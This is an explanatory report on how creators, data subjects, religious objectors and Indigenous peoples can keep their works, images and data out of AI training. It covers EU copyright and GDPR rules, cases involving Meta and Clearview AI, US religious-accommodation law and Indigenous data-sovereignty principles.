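Many creators think Article 4 should require them to opt in, and the U.S. Copyright Office has called an opt-out inconsistent with the principle that copying requires permission. The rule also allows copying the work of people who don't know how to opt out, and most of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed did not know of robots.txt. Creators also argue that the exception, adopted in 2019, was meant for finding patterns in texts, not for producing pictures and articles that compete with the originals.

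The last objection can also be made under international copyright law, which allows exceptions only in special cases, and only if they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harm the rightholder. If generated pictures take commissions from the illustrators whose work trained the model, that looks like unreasonable harm. The Hamburg appeal court found no such harm in LAION's copying, but it was judging copying done to check a photograph against its caption, which cannot compete with the photograph. The Advocate General applied the same test to training itself and still saw no reason to read the exception more narrowly.

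Developers reply that an opt-in rule would force them to drop all material whose owners they cannot find, or to train in countries with looser rules. Large companies could afford licences from big publishers, but smaller developers and open projects could not. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026), written by copyright scholars, shares part of this concern. It warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which multinationals offer AI as a service, without settling whether creators consent or how they share in the revenue.

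Supporters of the opt-out also expect it to lead to deals, since a rightholder who can refuse permission can ask for payment. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel objects that the Advocate General's opinion depends on publishers being able to bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. It is more doubtful that individuals can bargain, since a developer loses little by doing without one illustrator's pictures and so has little reason to make her an offer.

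An opt-in rule would mostly protect people who own their work and do not know they can opt out. For them it would be a large improvement, and the burden on developers is a stronger reason to make licences easier to obtain than to treat silence as consent. The rule would help the elders far less, because developers would still need to ask the photographer rather than them.

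## Data protection law: objecting to the use of personal data

The village elders had no copyright to reserve, because the visitor who photographed their ceremony owned the picture. Data protection law gives rights to the people it shows. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is any information about an identifiable person. A villager's recognisable face in the photograph is therefore her personal data, whoever holds the copyright, and she can object to its use. A traditional song or the ceremony itself is not personal data. The GDPR also does not cover the dead, so it does little for a community that wants to protect recordings of its late elders.

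### Why developers rely on legitimate interests

The GDPR requires anyone who uses personal data to have one of six legal bases. The best known is consent, which is opt-in. People must know what the data is for and can withdraw consent at any time. A developer that trains on a copy of much of the web cannot realistically get consent, because it has no way to contact most of the people named or pictured there. Most developers in Europe therefore rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which requires no agreement but gives people a right to object.

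A company using this basis must pass a three-part test. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national data protection authorities, issued at the Irish authority's request, explains how the test applies to AI. According to the opinion, the company must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot can qualify, but collecting data in case it proves useful would be too speculative.

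The company must also need the personal data. If a model trained without personal data would achieve its aim just as well, the company is not allowed to use any. If it does need personal data, the amount must be proportionate to that aim.

Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against the interests of the people whose data it uses. The EDPB considers the kind of data, the scale of the collection, the possible harm, and whether people could reasonably expect this use. Someone who writes on her own public profile is in a different position from someone who may not know that a neighbour has mentioned her in a forum. Mentioning the use in a privacy policy is not enough to show that people could reasonably expect it.

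If people's interests outweigh the company's, the company can add safeguards. The EDPB's examples include letting people opt out unconditionally before training starts, leaving time between collecting the data and using it, and skipping websites whose owners object through robots.txt or ai.txt. These website signals can therefore matter in data protection law too, because a company that ignores them has one fewer safeguard to cite. However, the EDPB only suggests these safeguards, and its opinion guides data protection authorities but does not bind courts.

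### An objection under Article 21, step by step

Article 21 lets people object "on grounds relating to" their "particular situation". Suppose a woman began wearing a headscarf for religious reasons in her twenties. Her old sports club's website still shows a captioned team photograph of her at 17 with her hair uncovered, and a developer has copied the photograph into a training corpus.

She writes to the developer, gives the link, and explains that showing her hair to strangers goes against her beliefs. The developer must stop using her data in the picture unless it can demonstrate "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. It normally has one month to answer, or up to three in complicated cases. She can require it to stop using the data while it checks whether its grounds are strong enough. If it refuses or does not reply, she can complain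 to a data protection authority or go to court.

In the three-part test, the company fails only if the person's interests override its own, so an even balance favours the company. Once she objects, it favours her instead. The company would also struggle to show compelling reasons for keeping one photograph, since its model would hardly be worse without it. It has a better defence if it can show that it cannot identify her in its data, because it may then decline to act.

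If her objection succeeds, Article 17 entitles her to have the developer erase her data from the corpus. She has the same right if the developer used the data unlawfully from the start. Exceptions include freedom of expression and research that erasure would seriously impair. The sports club is responsible for its own website, so she has to ask it separately to remove the picture, or the next crawler will find it again.

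Unlike a copyright reservation, an objection under Article 21 depends on the objector's reasons, so religious and cultural reasons can carry legal weight. The woman can explain why the photograph affects her more than it affects her former teammates. A member of a persecuted minority who fears that a model could reveal where she lives has a stronger case. But she has to tell the company about her religion or origins, which she may have good reason to keep private. Someone who simply dislikes AI may have no "particular situation" to rely on. Many companies accept objections without reasons, and in those cases a religious reason makes no difference.

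Data protection law gives researchers less freedom than copyright law, under which a rightholder cannot opt a work out of a university's text and data mining. A speaker of a small language can object, on grounds relating to her situation, to a university's use of her recorded voice for research, unless the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. National laws can restrict this right. Her objection covers only her own data, so the university can still use recordings of her neighbours if they do not object.

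### Data that reveals religion or ethnic origin

Article 9 gives stronger protection to some data, including data that reveals ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify people, such as face measurements. Companies may not use such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Explicit consent is an exception but a legitimate interest is not, so the law starts from an opt-in rule for sensitive data.

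The exception that matters most for AI training covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this exception depends on whether the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. The EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT added that data is not covered merely because anyone can find it online. A man who writes about his faith on a public blog has probably made his religion public, but worshippers who appear in a visitor's photograph of a service have not.

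The Court also ruled that if someone collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item to which no exception applies. Read literally, this would make almost every large crawl of the web unlawful, since a crawler cannot avoid picking up information about somebody's religion or illness. Developers would then have to get permission or give up general web crawls. Courts and legislators have been reluctant to accept that result, and a German court soon found a way to avoid it.

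### Meta and its European users' posts

In June 2024 Meta told its European users that it would change its privacy policy on 26 June so that it could use their content to develop AI. It did not ask for consent, but users could object. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries and asked the authorities to treat them as urgent. It argued that the new policy covered public and non-public data and gave people no effective way to have their data forgotten. Meta postponed the training at the request of the Irish authority, its main data protection regulator in the EU.

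In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training its AI on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with the AI. According to HmbBfDI, Hamburg's data protection authority, the public material included photos, videos and captions, however old they were. Users who objected through the company's form received a confirmation. Those with several accounts had to object separately for each, unless they had linked them. Objections from 2024 remained valid if Meta had confirmed them.

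The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction, and the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta's training began. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* reports that the judges, applying the three-part test, accepted that developing a conversational assistant was a legitimate interest. They also accepted that Meta needed the data, because anonymised data, or data from its AI's users alone, would have led to a worse product.

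In weighing the interests, the judges distinguished three kinds of data. Users could expect Meta to train on anything they posted after 26 June 2024, because the company had announced it. The court could not find the same expectation for older posts, but their authors could object or make the posts private. People who appear in other users' posts could do neither. The court still decided against them, because it considered the interference fairly minor and specific harm unlikely.

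Meta's safeguards counted in its favour. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the company broke up names, telephone numbers and other direct identifiers in the data, but did not obscure faces in photographs. These safeguards give little protection to a person whose clothing shows her religion, or who objects to the use of her image itself.

On Article 9, the judges held that users who write about their own health or religion in a public post have manifestly made that information public. For sensitive data about other people, they assumed that the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal from the post or the training data. This resembles a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice let search engines wait for a request before dealing with sensitive data. The judges' approach avoids making every large crawl unlawful, but it turns the opt-in rule of Article 9 into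 an opt-out for people who may never learn that their data is there. The Cologne judges were unsure and indicated that they would refer the question to the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

A finding that users could expect the training from June 2024 is also generous to Meta, because many of the German users in noyb's survey had still not heard of the plan almost a year later.

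In *AI hot mess*, Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen-Nuremberg, criticises how the court reached its decision. Pesch relies partly on two people who attended the hearing, one of whom was involved on the consumer organisation's side. They say the judges were leaning the other way at that point. Pesch objects that the judges relied on informal statements by a Meta manager and gave weight to a one-page press release, which the Irish authority had issued the night before and which did not mention any provision of the GDPR. These are serious objections to a ruling that companies now cite, although a court in urgent proceedings has to decide quickly and cannot examine the evidence as it would in a full trial.

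Others think Meta did more than it had to. *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* notes that the company went beyond Article 21 by offering both users and non-users an unconditional opt-out. It argues that requiring consent from a company that can easily notify its users is inconsistent with accepting legitimate interests as a legal basis for developers who scrape strangers' data. However, a company that can easily notify its users can usually ask for their consent too. The EDPB similarly says that whether less intrusive means exist may depend on whether the company has a direct relationship with the people concerned. Pesch also gives Meta some credit in comparison with X, where many users learned from a viral post that xAI was training its Grok model on their posts by default.

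The authorities did not stop the training. At the hearing, according to Pesch's sources, Hamburg's commissioner expressed serious concerns and announced urgent measures against Meta in Germany. The commissioner dropped the plan after the ruling to keep the European approach consistent. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, applied for another injunction in June 2025. The Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed the application in August because it saw no urgency, and did not decide whether the training was lawful. The Irish authority told Meta to improve its objection form and chose to monitor the training. Neither German court decided the matter in a full trial.

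### The people whom the form does not reach

Meta's objection form for account holders covers only what they post themselves. If a visitor posts a photograph of a village ceremony on a public Instagram account, an objection that a villager makes through her own account does not cover that photograph.

Article 21 covers all personal data "concerning" the objector, whoever published it. The villager could therefore write to Meta about the photograph, explain why it matters to her religion, and demand that the company leave her out. In practice, though, she has to know that the picture exists and tell Meta where it is. Meta could look for her in other pictures by measuring her face, but that would involve a machine handling her image, which is what she objects to.

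Meta's separate form for people without accounts may also not help someone who wants to keep her face in a stranger's Instagram post out of training. HmbBfDI describes the form in connection with data that Meta collected from the public internet or licensed from other companies.

Private messages can also reach Meta's AI through other people. According to Pesch, by September 2025 Meta said on its objection page that it did not train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI. One member of a prayer group could therefore pass on what the others had written by asking Meta's chatbot to summarise the group's conversation. The others' objections would not necessarily cover those messages, because they were shared from someone else's account.

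### Brazil's order against Meta

Meta changed its privacy policy for Brazilian users in the same month as for Europeans, and in Brazil the regulator acted before any court did. On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered the company to stop using personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais (roughly 9,000 US dollars) for each day it failed to comply. The authority saw signs that Meta lacked a suitable legal basis, had not informed people clearly, had made it too hard to object, and was using children's data without proper safeguards. Meta responded by switching off some of its generative AI features in Brazil.

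The ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to a plan to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and offer a form to people without an account. Meta could not use the data of users under 18 until the authority decided whether to allow it.

Brazilians thus ended up with an opt-out much like the European one. The order brought clearer notices and easier forms within two months. The opt-out also went further than the text of the law guarantees, because Brazil's data protection act lets people object to the use of their data without consent only if that use breaches the act. But the authority did not require consent, and the plan left Brazilians who appear in other people's posts with the same difficulties as Europeans.

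### When the model itself contains personal data

An objection made before training can keep personal data out of the model. After training, the effect of an objection depends on whether the law treats the model itself as personal data, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. On that view, a company could meet its obligations to a person by deleting their data from the training corpus, without changing the model.

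The European Data Protection Board holds that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its weights even though the weights contain no record that anyone could look up. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model, and that the model reveals it in response to queries, whether or not the user intended this.

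Authorities have to consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model that only a company's employees can access may pass, while the same model might fail once its weights are public, because an unknown number of people can then attack it with unknown methods. Tests can prove resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. Some models fail by design, such as the EDPB's example of a model trained on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice.

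If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB distinguishes three situations:

| Situation after unlawful training | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and the same company uses it | The company's later use may be unlawful too, and authorities decide case by case |
| The model contains personal data and another company uses it | That company should have checked where the model's data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach |
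| The developer has made the model truly anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not affect it |

In all three, authorities can punish the original breach by fining the developer, or by ordering it to erase part or all of the dataset or to delete the model. Deleting the model is the strongest remedy an objector could hope for, but the measure must be proportionate, and an authority would be unlikely to order it for a widely used model over one photograph. It is more likely to order the developer to retrain the model without the data or to prevent the model from reproducing it. The EDPB leaves open the technical question of whether a developer can remove one person's data from the weights without retraining.

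The last row of the table gives developers a reason to make their models anonymous, which protects people whose only concern is privacy. It does not help someone who objects to any use of her image, because the company may keep the benefit of having used it.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules through the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package that amends the GDPR and several other laws to cut companies' compliance costs. The part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the data protection part has not become law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February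 2027.

According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the member states' text would add an Article 88bis stating expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use. The right to object under Article 21 would apply to every use of personal data for AI, whatever its legal basis.

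The draft contains a new, narrow exception for sensitive data. Companies could not collect such data deliberately, but data collected incidentally could remain in training data. If they found it, they would have to delete it or, if deletion were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A mention of someone's religion in a web crawl would no longer make the whole collection unlawful. This would settle much of the question that the Cologne judges wanted to put to the Court of Justice, in the developers' favour.

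noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the result "digital expropriation" and argues that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, since the right already applies. This is true of companies that rely on legitimate interests, which most do. On Cornelißen's reading the text would extend the right to other legal bases, but that would be a small gain. The Commission's original draft had offered more, an unconditional right to object to AI training. Under Article 21 as it stands, companies can ask for a reason and reject it, so religious and cultural grounds would keep their legal importance, and people without such grounds would depend on companies' goodwill.

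The member states were divided. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, while noyb names Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. Both may be right, because Germany's main complaint, according to Cornelißen, concerned the protection of trade secrets. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) notes that the member states kept the existing definition of personal data. A separate clause would still reduce the data whose use people can object to, because pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal for a company that cannot identify the people behind it.

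### Training switches in chatbots

People also give AI companies data directly when they use a chatbot, for example by asking about a religious doubt or pasting in a letter from a relative. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default and let them opt out. The effect of opting out on earlier conversations differs between companies, and they can change their rules. Anthropic did not train on ordinary consumer chats by default until the autumn of 2025, when it asked users to choose, with the setting already switched to allow training.

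Under the rules in force at that time, ChatGPT users who turned off "Improve the model for everyone" kept their new conversations out of training. OpenAI did not promise the same for earlier conversations, and if a user rated an answer, the whole conversation could still be used for training. When users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude turned training off, Anthropic also stopped using their stored chats for future training, but it could not withdraw them from training that had already begun. Google's setting for Gemini covered future chats. If a human reviewer had already seen a conversation, Google could keep it for up to three years, even after the user deleted it. All three companies excluded business customers' data from training by default.

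Meta at first gave users no such choice. According to Pesch, its objection form covered both people's public posts and their interactions with its AI by September 2025.

Only the account holder can use these switches. If a woman pastes her brother's letter into a chatbot, she can decide whether the company trains on it, but he cannot, even if the letter describes his illness or faith. He could object under Article 21 if he learned of it, but he would first have to ask her which chatbot she had used.

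## Religious objection to being photographed, scanned or recorded

Religious reasons can strengthen a GDPR objection, but people usually object under the GDPR after somebody has taken the picture. Many believers want to refuse the photograph, scan or recording itself. The law helps them most when an employer, a school or an official has to ask them for it, because they can then refuse and the person asking must respond.

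### What believers object to

The Old Order Amish, a traditional Christian community in North America, commonly refuse to pose for photographs. In a 2006 lawsuit against the US government, one couple said they believed that photographs are "graven images", which the Second Commandment forbids, and that their community could shun them if they allowed one (The Vindicator, *Amish couple sues federal government*). Another reason is to avoid pride. *Graven Images, Amish Aesthetics, And The "Affirmative Lie"* (Fair-Schulz, 2012) recounts that when an outsider asked a Mr Yoder for a picture, he bowed his head slightly and said "we wouldn't appreciate that".

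Amish practice varies. The writer of Amish Heritage's *Amish and Photographs* grew up in the New Order, another Amish group, and appears in most of the 1990s photographs that illustrate the article. Amish America's *The Amish & Photography* reports that the rule against posing generally holds, but that most Amish have little problem with pictures of their farms, buggies and businesses and often use them in advertisements. According to Amish365, the answer to a request for a portrait would have been "absolutely not" fifty years ago, but is now less clear-cut. Someone who objects only to posing may not mind a tourist's distant snapshot, while someone who thinks any likeness is an idol has reason to object to it, and also to the new faces an image generator could produce after training on it.

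Some Christians object to biometric identification because the Book of Revelation describes a mark on the right hand or forehead without which nobody can buy or sell. Kaye Beach objected to measurements of her face for this reason. Beverly Butcher, a coal miner in West Virginia, objected to a hand scanner, which he saw as part of an identification system for the Antichrist. His own pastor disagreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Defends Mark of the Beast Ruling*.

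Objections to recording worship often apply only to particular rites or days. Catholic canon law punishes anyone who records a confession, real or staged, with a technical device, yet the Church broadcasts many of its masses. Orthodox Jewish authorities generally forbid operating a camera on the Sabbath, but this objection does not apply to ordinary weekday services. The Conservative movement's law committee decided in 2020 to permit streamed Sabbath services under certain conditions. Indigenous peoples who close their ceremonies to cameras often cite their authority as a people over their sacred knowledge, as well as individual belief.

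### Photographs that the state requires

The government rejected the immigration petition of the couple in the 2006 lawsuit because they had not supplied two passport-style pictures. Peaceful Societies (2019) describes a similar dispute in Indiana. An Amish widower with 11 children had married a Canadian woman who had entered the United States legally. She applied for permanent residence in 2015 and completed the paperwork and interviews, but would not provide a photograph. Under a 1993 federal law, the US government may substantially burden a person's religious practice only if it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim.

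Courts have ruled both for and against religious objectors to driving licence photographs. In 1984 an American appeal court ordered Nebraska to give Frances Quaring, who also relied on the Second Commandment, a licence without a photograph. The state already issued such licences to some other drivers. The Supreme Court split evenly, which left the decision in place.

The Canadian province of Alberta exempted religious objectors from driving licence photographs for almost 30 years. In 2003 it began requiring a photograph from everyone so that it could use face recognition to catch people who held licences under several names. The Hutterites of the Wilson Colony, a communal Christian group, sued and lost by four votes to three in Canada's Supreme Court in 2009. The majority thought exemptions would weaken a database that compares each new face with all the others. The dissenters replied that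 more than 700,000 Albertans had no driving licence and so were not in the database.

Quaring needed only a licence without a photograph. Face recognition made the Hutterites' request harder to grant, because the province wanted their photographs in its database even if their licences didn't show them.

### The hand scanner at Consol Energy

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires American employers to accommodate religious practice unless doing so would cause undue hardship. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, took up Butcher's case.

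Butcher had worked at the mine for more than 35 years when its owner, Consol Energy, introduced the scanner in 2012 to record attendance. He explained his belief in a letter and offered to report to his supervisor or use a time clock, as he had before. Consol gave him a letter from the scanner's manufacturer with its own reading of Revelation, according to Baker Donelson's *Employers Be Wary of Judging Sincerely Held Beliefs*. Since the mark belonged on the right hand, the company suggested he scan his left, but Butcher objected to the identification system whichever hand he used.

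Meanwhile, Consol let two workers with hand injuries type their personnel numbers on a keypad instead of using the scanner. The EEOC's *Reply Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Cross-Appellant* quotes an internal message that reads "let's make our religious objector use his left hand". The brief is one party's account, but it cites testimony from Consol's own managers that letting Butcher bypass the scanner would have cost nothing. He retired after Consol threatened to dismiss him.

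In January 2015 a jury found that Consol had broken the law and awarded him $150,000. According to the EEOC's *Court Awards Over Half Million Dollars Against Consol Energy/Consolidation Coal* (2015), the judge added lost pay, bringing the total to $586,860, and barred the companies for three years from refusing religious accommodation over hand scanning. The EEOC also asked for punitive damages but did not get them. The federal appeal court upheld the outcome in June 2017 (Justia, *EEOC v. Consol Energy, Inc*, 2017), and the Supreme Court declined to hear Consol's appeal the following February.

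The appeal judges held that neither an employer nor a court may question whether a sincere religious belief is correct. The manufacturer's reading of Revelation and the pastor's disagreement therefore did not defeat Butcher's claim. His case was unusually strong because Consol refused him the keypad it already let others use. A worker whose employer has no other system would have to persuade a court that setting one up is not too costly.

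### Groff, Mahmoud and AI tools

In 2023 the Supreme Court made it harder for employers to refuse religious accommodations because of cost. For decades, lower courts had let them refuse any accommodation that cost more than a trivial amount, according to the *Religious Accommodations Brown Bag Outline* (2026) from the OCWR, the office that oversees workplace rights in Congress. The case, *Groff v. DeJoy*, involved Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian mail carrier who would not work on Sundays. The Court held that an employer must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business" to refuse an accommodation.

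According to the Ninth Circuit's *10.19 Civil Rights—Title VII—Defense—Undue Hardship in Religious Accommodation Cases* (2025), a note to federal judges, colleagues' hostility to a religion does not count as hardship. Employers can still win, and the note cites a fire service that defeated a claim over its Covid-19 vaccine mandate in 2025.

The known AI cases concern workers who do not want to use AI. David Durman, a humanist who edits grant applications at the University of Kentucky, asked for an exemption before anyone required him to use it. *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the university agreed in September 2026. Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist software engineer in North Carolina, had obtained an exemption in May. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) points out that neither case sets a precedent, because the employers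 agreed to the exemptions.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied *Groff* to an AI tool, though one may soon have to. FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* reports that the EEOC's June 2026 enforcement plan lists religious accommodation among its chair's priorities. Law360's *EEOC Making Good On Promise To Combat Religious Bias* reports that the agency filed about 50% more religious discrimination suits in the 2026 fiscal year.

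The keypad example could also apply to AI. A lawyer told HR Dive that if an employer has let people avoid AI for non-religious reasons and they still did their jobs, a jury will take that into account. But as AI becomes part of more tasks, employers may find it harder to accommodate people who work without it. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that an engineer may be harder to exempt than someone who rarely needs the tools, and that an accommodation may stop being reasonable within a year. The University of Kentucky also says it may review its accommodations as the technology and jobs change.

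In a separate case, *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three in June 2025 that a Maryland school district had probably violated parents' religious freedom by refusing to let them withdraw their children from lessons with LGBTQ+ storybooks. The ruling entitled the parents to a preliminary injunction while the case continued (Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks*).

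The wider effect of the ruling in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* is uncertain. An education law commentary (LAPIS, 2026) predicts less drastic changes than some feared, while Katskee and Lupu (2026) think that systems for handling opt-outs may disrupt teaching considerably. Both draw on the same Maryland school district, and neither includes a case about AI. No court appears to have extended the ruling to classroom AI.

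A parent who tried would have to show that the lessons interfere with the child's religious upbringing. Interference seems more plausible for a chatbot that discusses marriage or God than for one that teaches fractions. But excusing the child from the lesson would not settle what the software company may do with essays the child has already typed.

### Permission before the scan

Butcher had to explain and defend his belief, but parents and pupils in England and Wales can refuse a school's fingerprint or face recognition system without giving a reason. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, schools and colleges must notify a pupil's parents and get written consent from at least one of them before using the pupil's fingerprint or face in an automated system, for example to pay for lunch. They may not go ahead if another parent objects in writing, and a pupil's refusal overrides the consent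 of both parents. In either case, the school must offer another reasonable way to get the same service, such as a card.

In 2023, Chelmer Valley High School in Essex introduced face recognition in its canteen. It sent parents a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part, and treated no reply as consent. The UK's data protection regulator reprimanded the school in 2024, noting that most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves and that the parental opt-out had taken that choice away from them.

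Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires most private companies to obtain a written release before taking a fingerprint or scanning a hand or face. They must first state in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that a mother could sue the amusement park company Six Flags, which had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass, without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as a single violation.

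| Law | Permission before the scan | Religious reason needed | Another way to be served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US employers) | Not required | Yes | Yes, unless it causes undue hardship |
| Protection of Freedoms Act (schools in England and Wales) | Required | No | Yes |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Required | No | Not guaranteed |

Illinois lets an employer make the release a condition of employment, so a miner there with Butcher's objection could lose his job for refusing to sign. He would also need to rely on Title VII.

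### When nobody asks

People scanned by a street camera cannot choose to use a card or keypad instead. In a 2019 case about South Wales Police's use of face recognition, the English High Court accepted that the system processes biometric data from everybody it scans, although the police deleted the data almost at once if a face was not on their watchlist. Deletion would not satisfy somebody who, like Beach, objects to the measurement itself. Trying to avoid the scan can also attract police attention. During a police trial in east London that year, a man pulled his clothing over his face as he passed the cameras. Officers stopped him, photographed him anyway and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

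Smart glasses make it harder to notice when someone is taking a photograph or recording, because they look like ordinary glasses apart from a small light that shows when they are recording. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's glasses to a face search engine and could look up strangers' names and home addresses. A congregation can ask visitors to take such glasses off at the door, but only if someone recognises them. When a crawler copies a photograph that is already online, the person in it is not present to refuse.

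### Leaving a face out of Clearview AI

The American company Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from the open internet, converts each face into a list of numbers, and sells searches of the resulting database, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains. Police officers can submit a picture and get back others of the same person. A 2022 legal settlement required Clearview to let Illinois residents ask for exclusion from its search results, but they had to upload a photograph of their face to do so.

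Suppose that each vector has three numbers, although real ones have hundreds. The objector's uploaded picture gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). The next week the crawler finds two new faces:

- (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) ≈ 0.14 from hers
- (0.7, 0.3, 0.6), at a distance of √(0.5² + 0.6² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.81 from hers

If the system treats anything closer than 0.4 as the same person, it blocks the first picture and keeps the second, but it has to measure both faces to tell them apart. It also has to keep the objector's vector for as long as it collects pictures, so that it can recognise her when the crawler finds her again. To use this remedy, Beach would have had to accept the measurement she objected to.

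A company could avoid this by storing only the faces of people who have enrolled. Clearview's business depends on finding people who have not.

European regulators treated the whole database as unlawful. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview 20 million euros. France added 5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with the regulator's order, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, is not known to have paid any of these fines. When noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, it said the authorities had found no way to enforce them.

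Clearview's £7.5 million British fine is still in dispute. A lower tribunal held that the company was outside the regulator's reach, but an appeal tribunal reversed this in October 2025, according to the regulator's own statement, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025). The appeal judges did not decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026), and Clearview has permission to appeal again.

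In the United States, Clearview could not afford a large cash settlement of the claims under Illinois's law and similar laws. In 2025 a federal judge approved a deal that gives the people affected a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million by an earlier estimate. A person who considers the database sinful would therefore be paid from the company's commercial success.

### Why accommodation seldom reaches training

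Title VII governs what employers ask of their workers, and the constitutional right to religious freedom restrains governments. A developer that trains on a stranger's photograph is usually neither that person's employer nor a government, so even a believer who shares Butcher's conviction cannot seek an accommodation from the developer under either law.

Even a successful request may not cover later use of the data. Durman does not have to use AI himself, but the university may still expect him to attend meetings that involve it and to submit material through websites that use it, according to Mollman. The reported terms do not prevent an AI company from training on what he writes.

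A worker might have a better claim if the employer itself asked to record her voice to train a model, because she could refuse on religious grounds, as she could any other request from her employer. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, or on any religious demand to keep a person's data out of AI training.

Illinois's law comes closer, because companies must state the specific purpose for which they collect a face scan. In 2019 IBM released measurements of about a million faces from Flickr photographs to help researchers train face recognition on a wider variety of people. Illinois residents in the dataset sued IBM, as well as Microsoft and Amazon, which had obtained it. Microsoft and Amazon won in 2022 because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. The residents sued over missing consent, so a religious reason would not have changed the result.

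## Indigenous data sovereignty: opting out as a people

Beverly Butcher could refuse to have his own hand scanned, but one person's refusal cannot protect a language, a ceremony or a people's genetic history, because these do not belong to one person. Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge, even when somebody else collected it. This would let a people refuse as a group or agree on its own conditions.

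### The principles

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Article 31 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and the intellectual property in them. Its examples include genetic resources, oral traditions, designs and performing arts. The article sets no time limit and requires no known author, so it covers old songs that copyright does not protect. But the declaration is not a treaty, and a community generally cannot sue an AI company for breaching it. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four later endorsed it.

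First Nations in Canada had already written their own principles. In 1998 the committee behind a health survey agreed on ownership, control and access, and soon added possession to make the acronym OCAP. In *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, the First Nations Information Governance Centre explains that a community owns information about itself collectively, as an individual owns personal information. Control extends to every stage of a research project. Access means that the community can see data about itself no matter who holds it, and can decide who else sees it. Possession is physical control of the data, which the Centre regards as the way to protect ownership. For example, a university has to ask before putting a community's interviews to a new use if the community keeps them, but if they are on the university's server, the community can object only if it hears about the new use.

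The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) sets out four principles meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. The first, collective benefit, means that a people should share in the value its data creates. The second, authority to control, includes "collective and individual rights to free, prior, and informed consent". Under the third, responsibility, those who use the data must show openly how their use supports the people concerned. Under the fourth, ethics, the people concerned judge the harms and benefits, and the data should carry a record of where it came from, why it was collected and what limits apply to later uses. A developer who respected those limits could not train a chatbot on a dictionary project's recordings merely because they were online.

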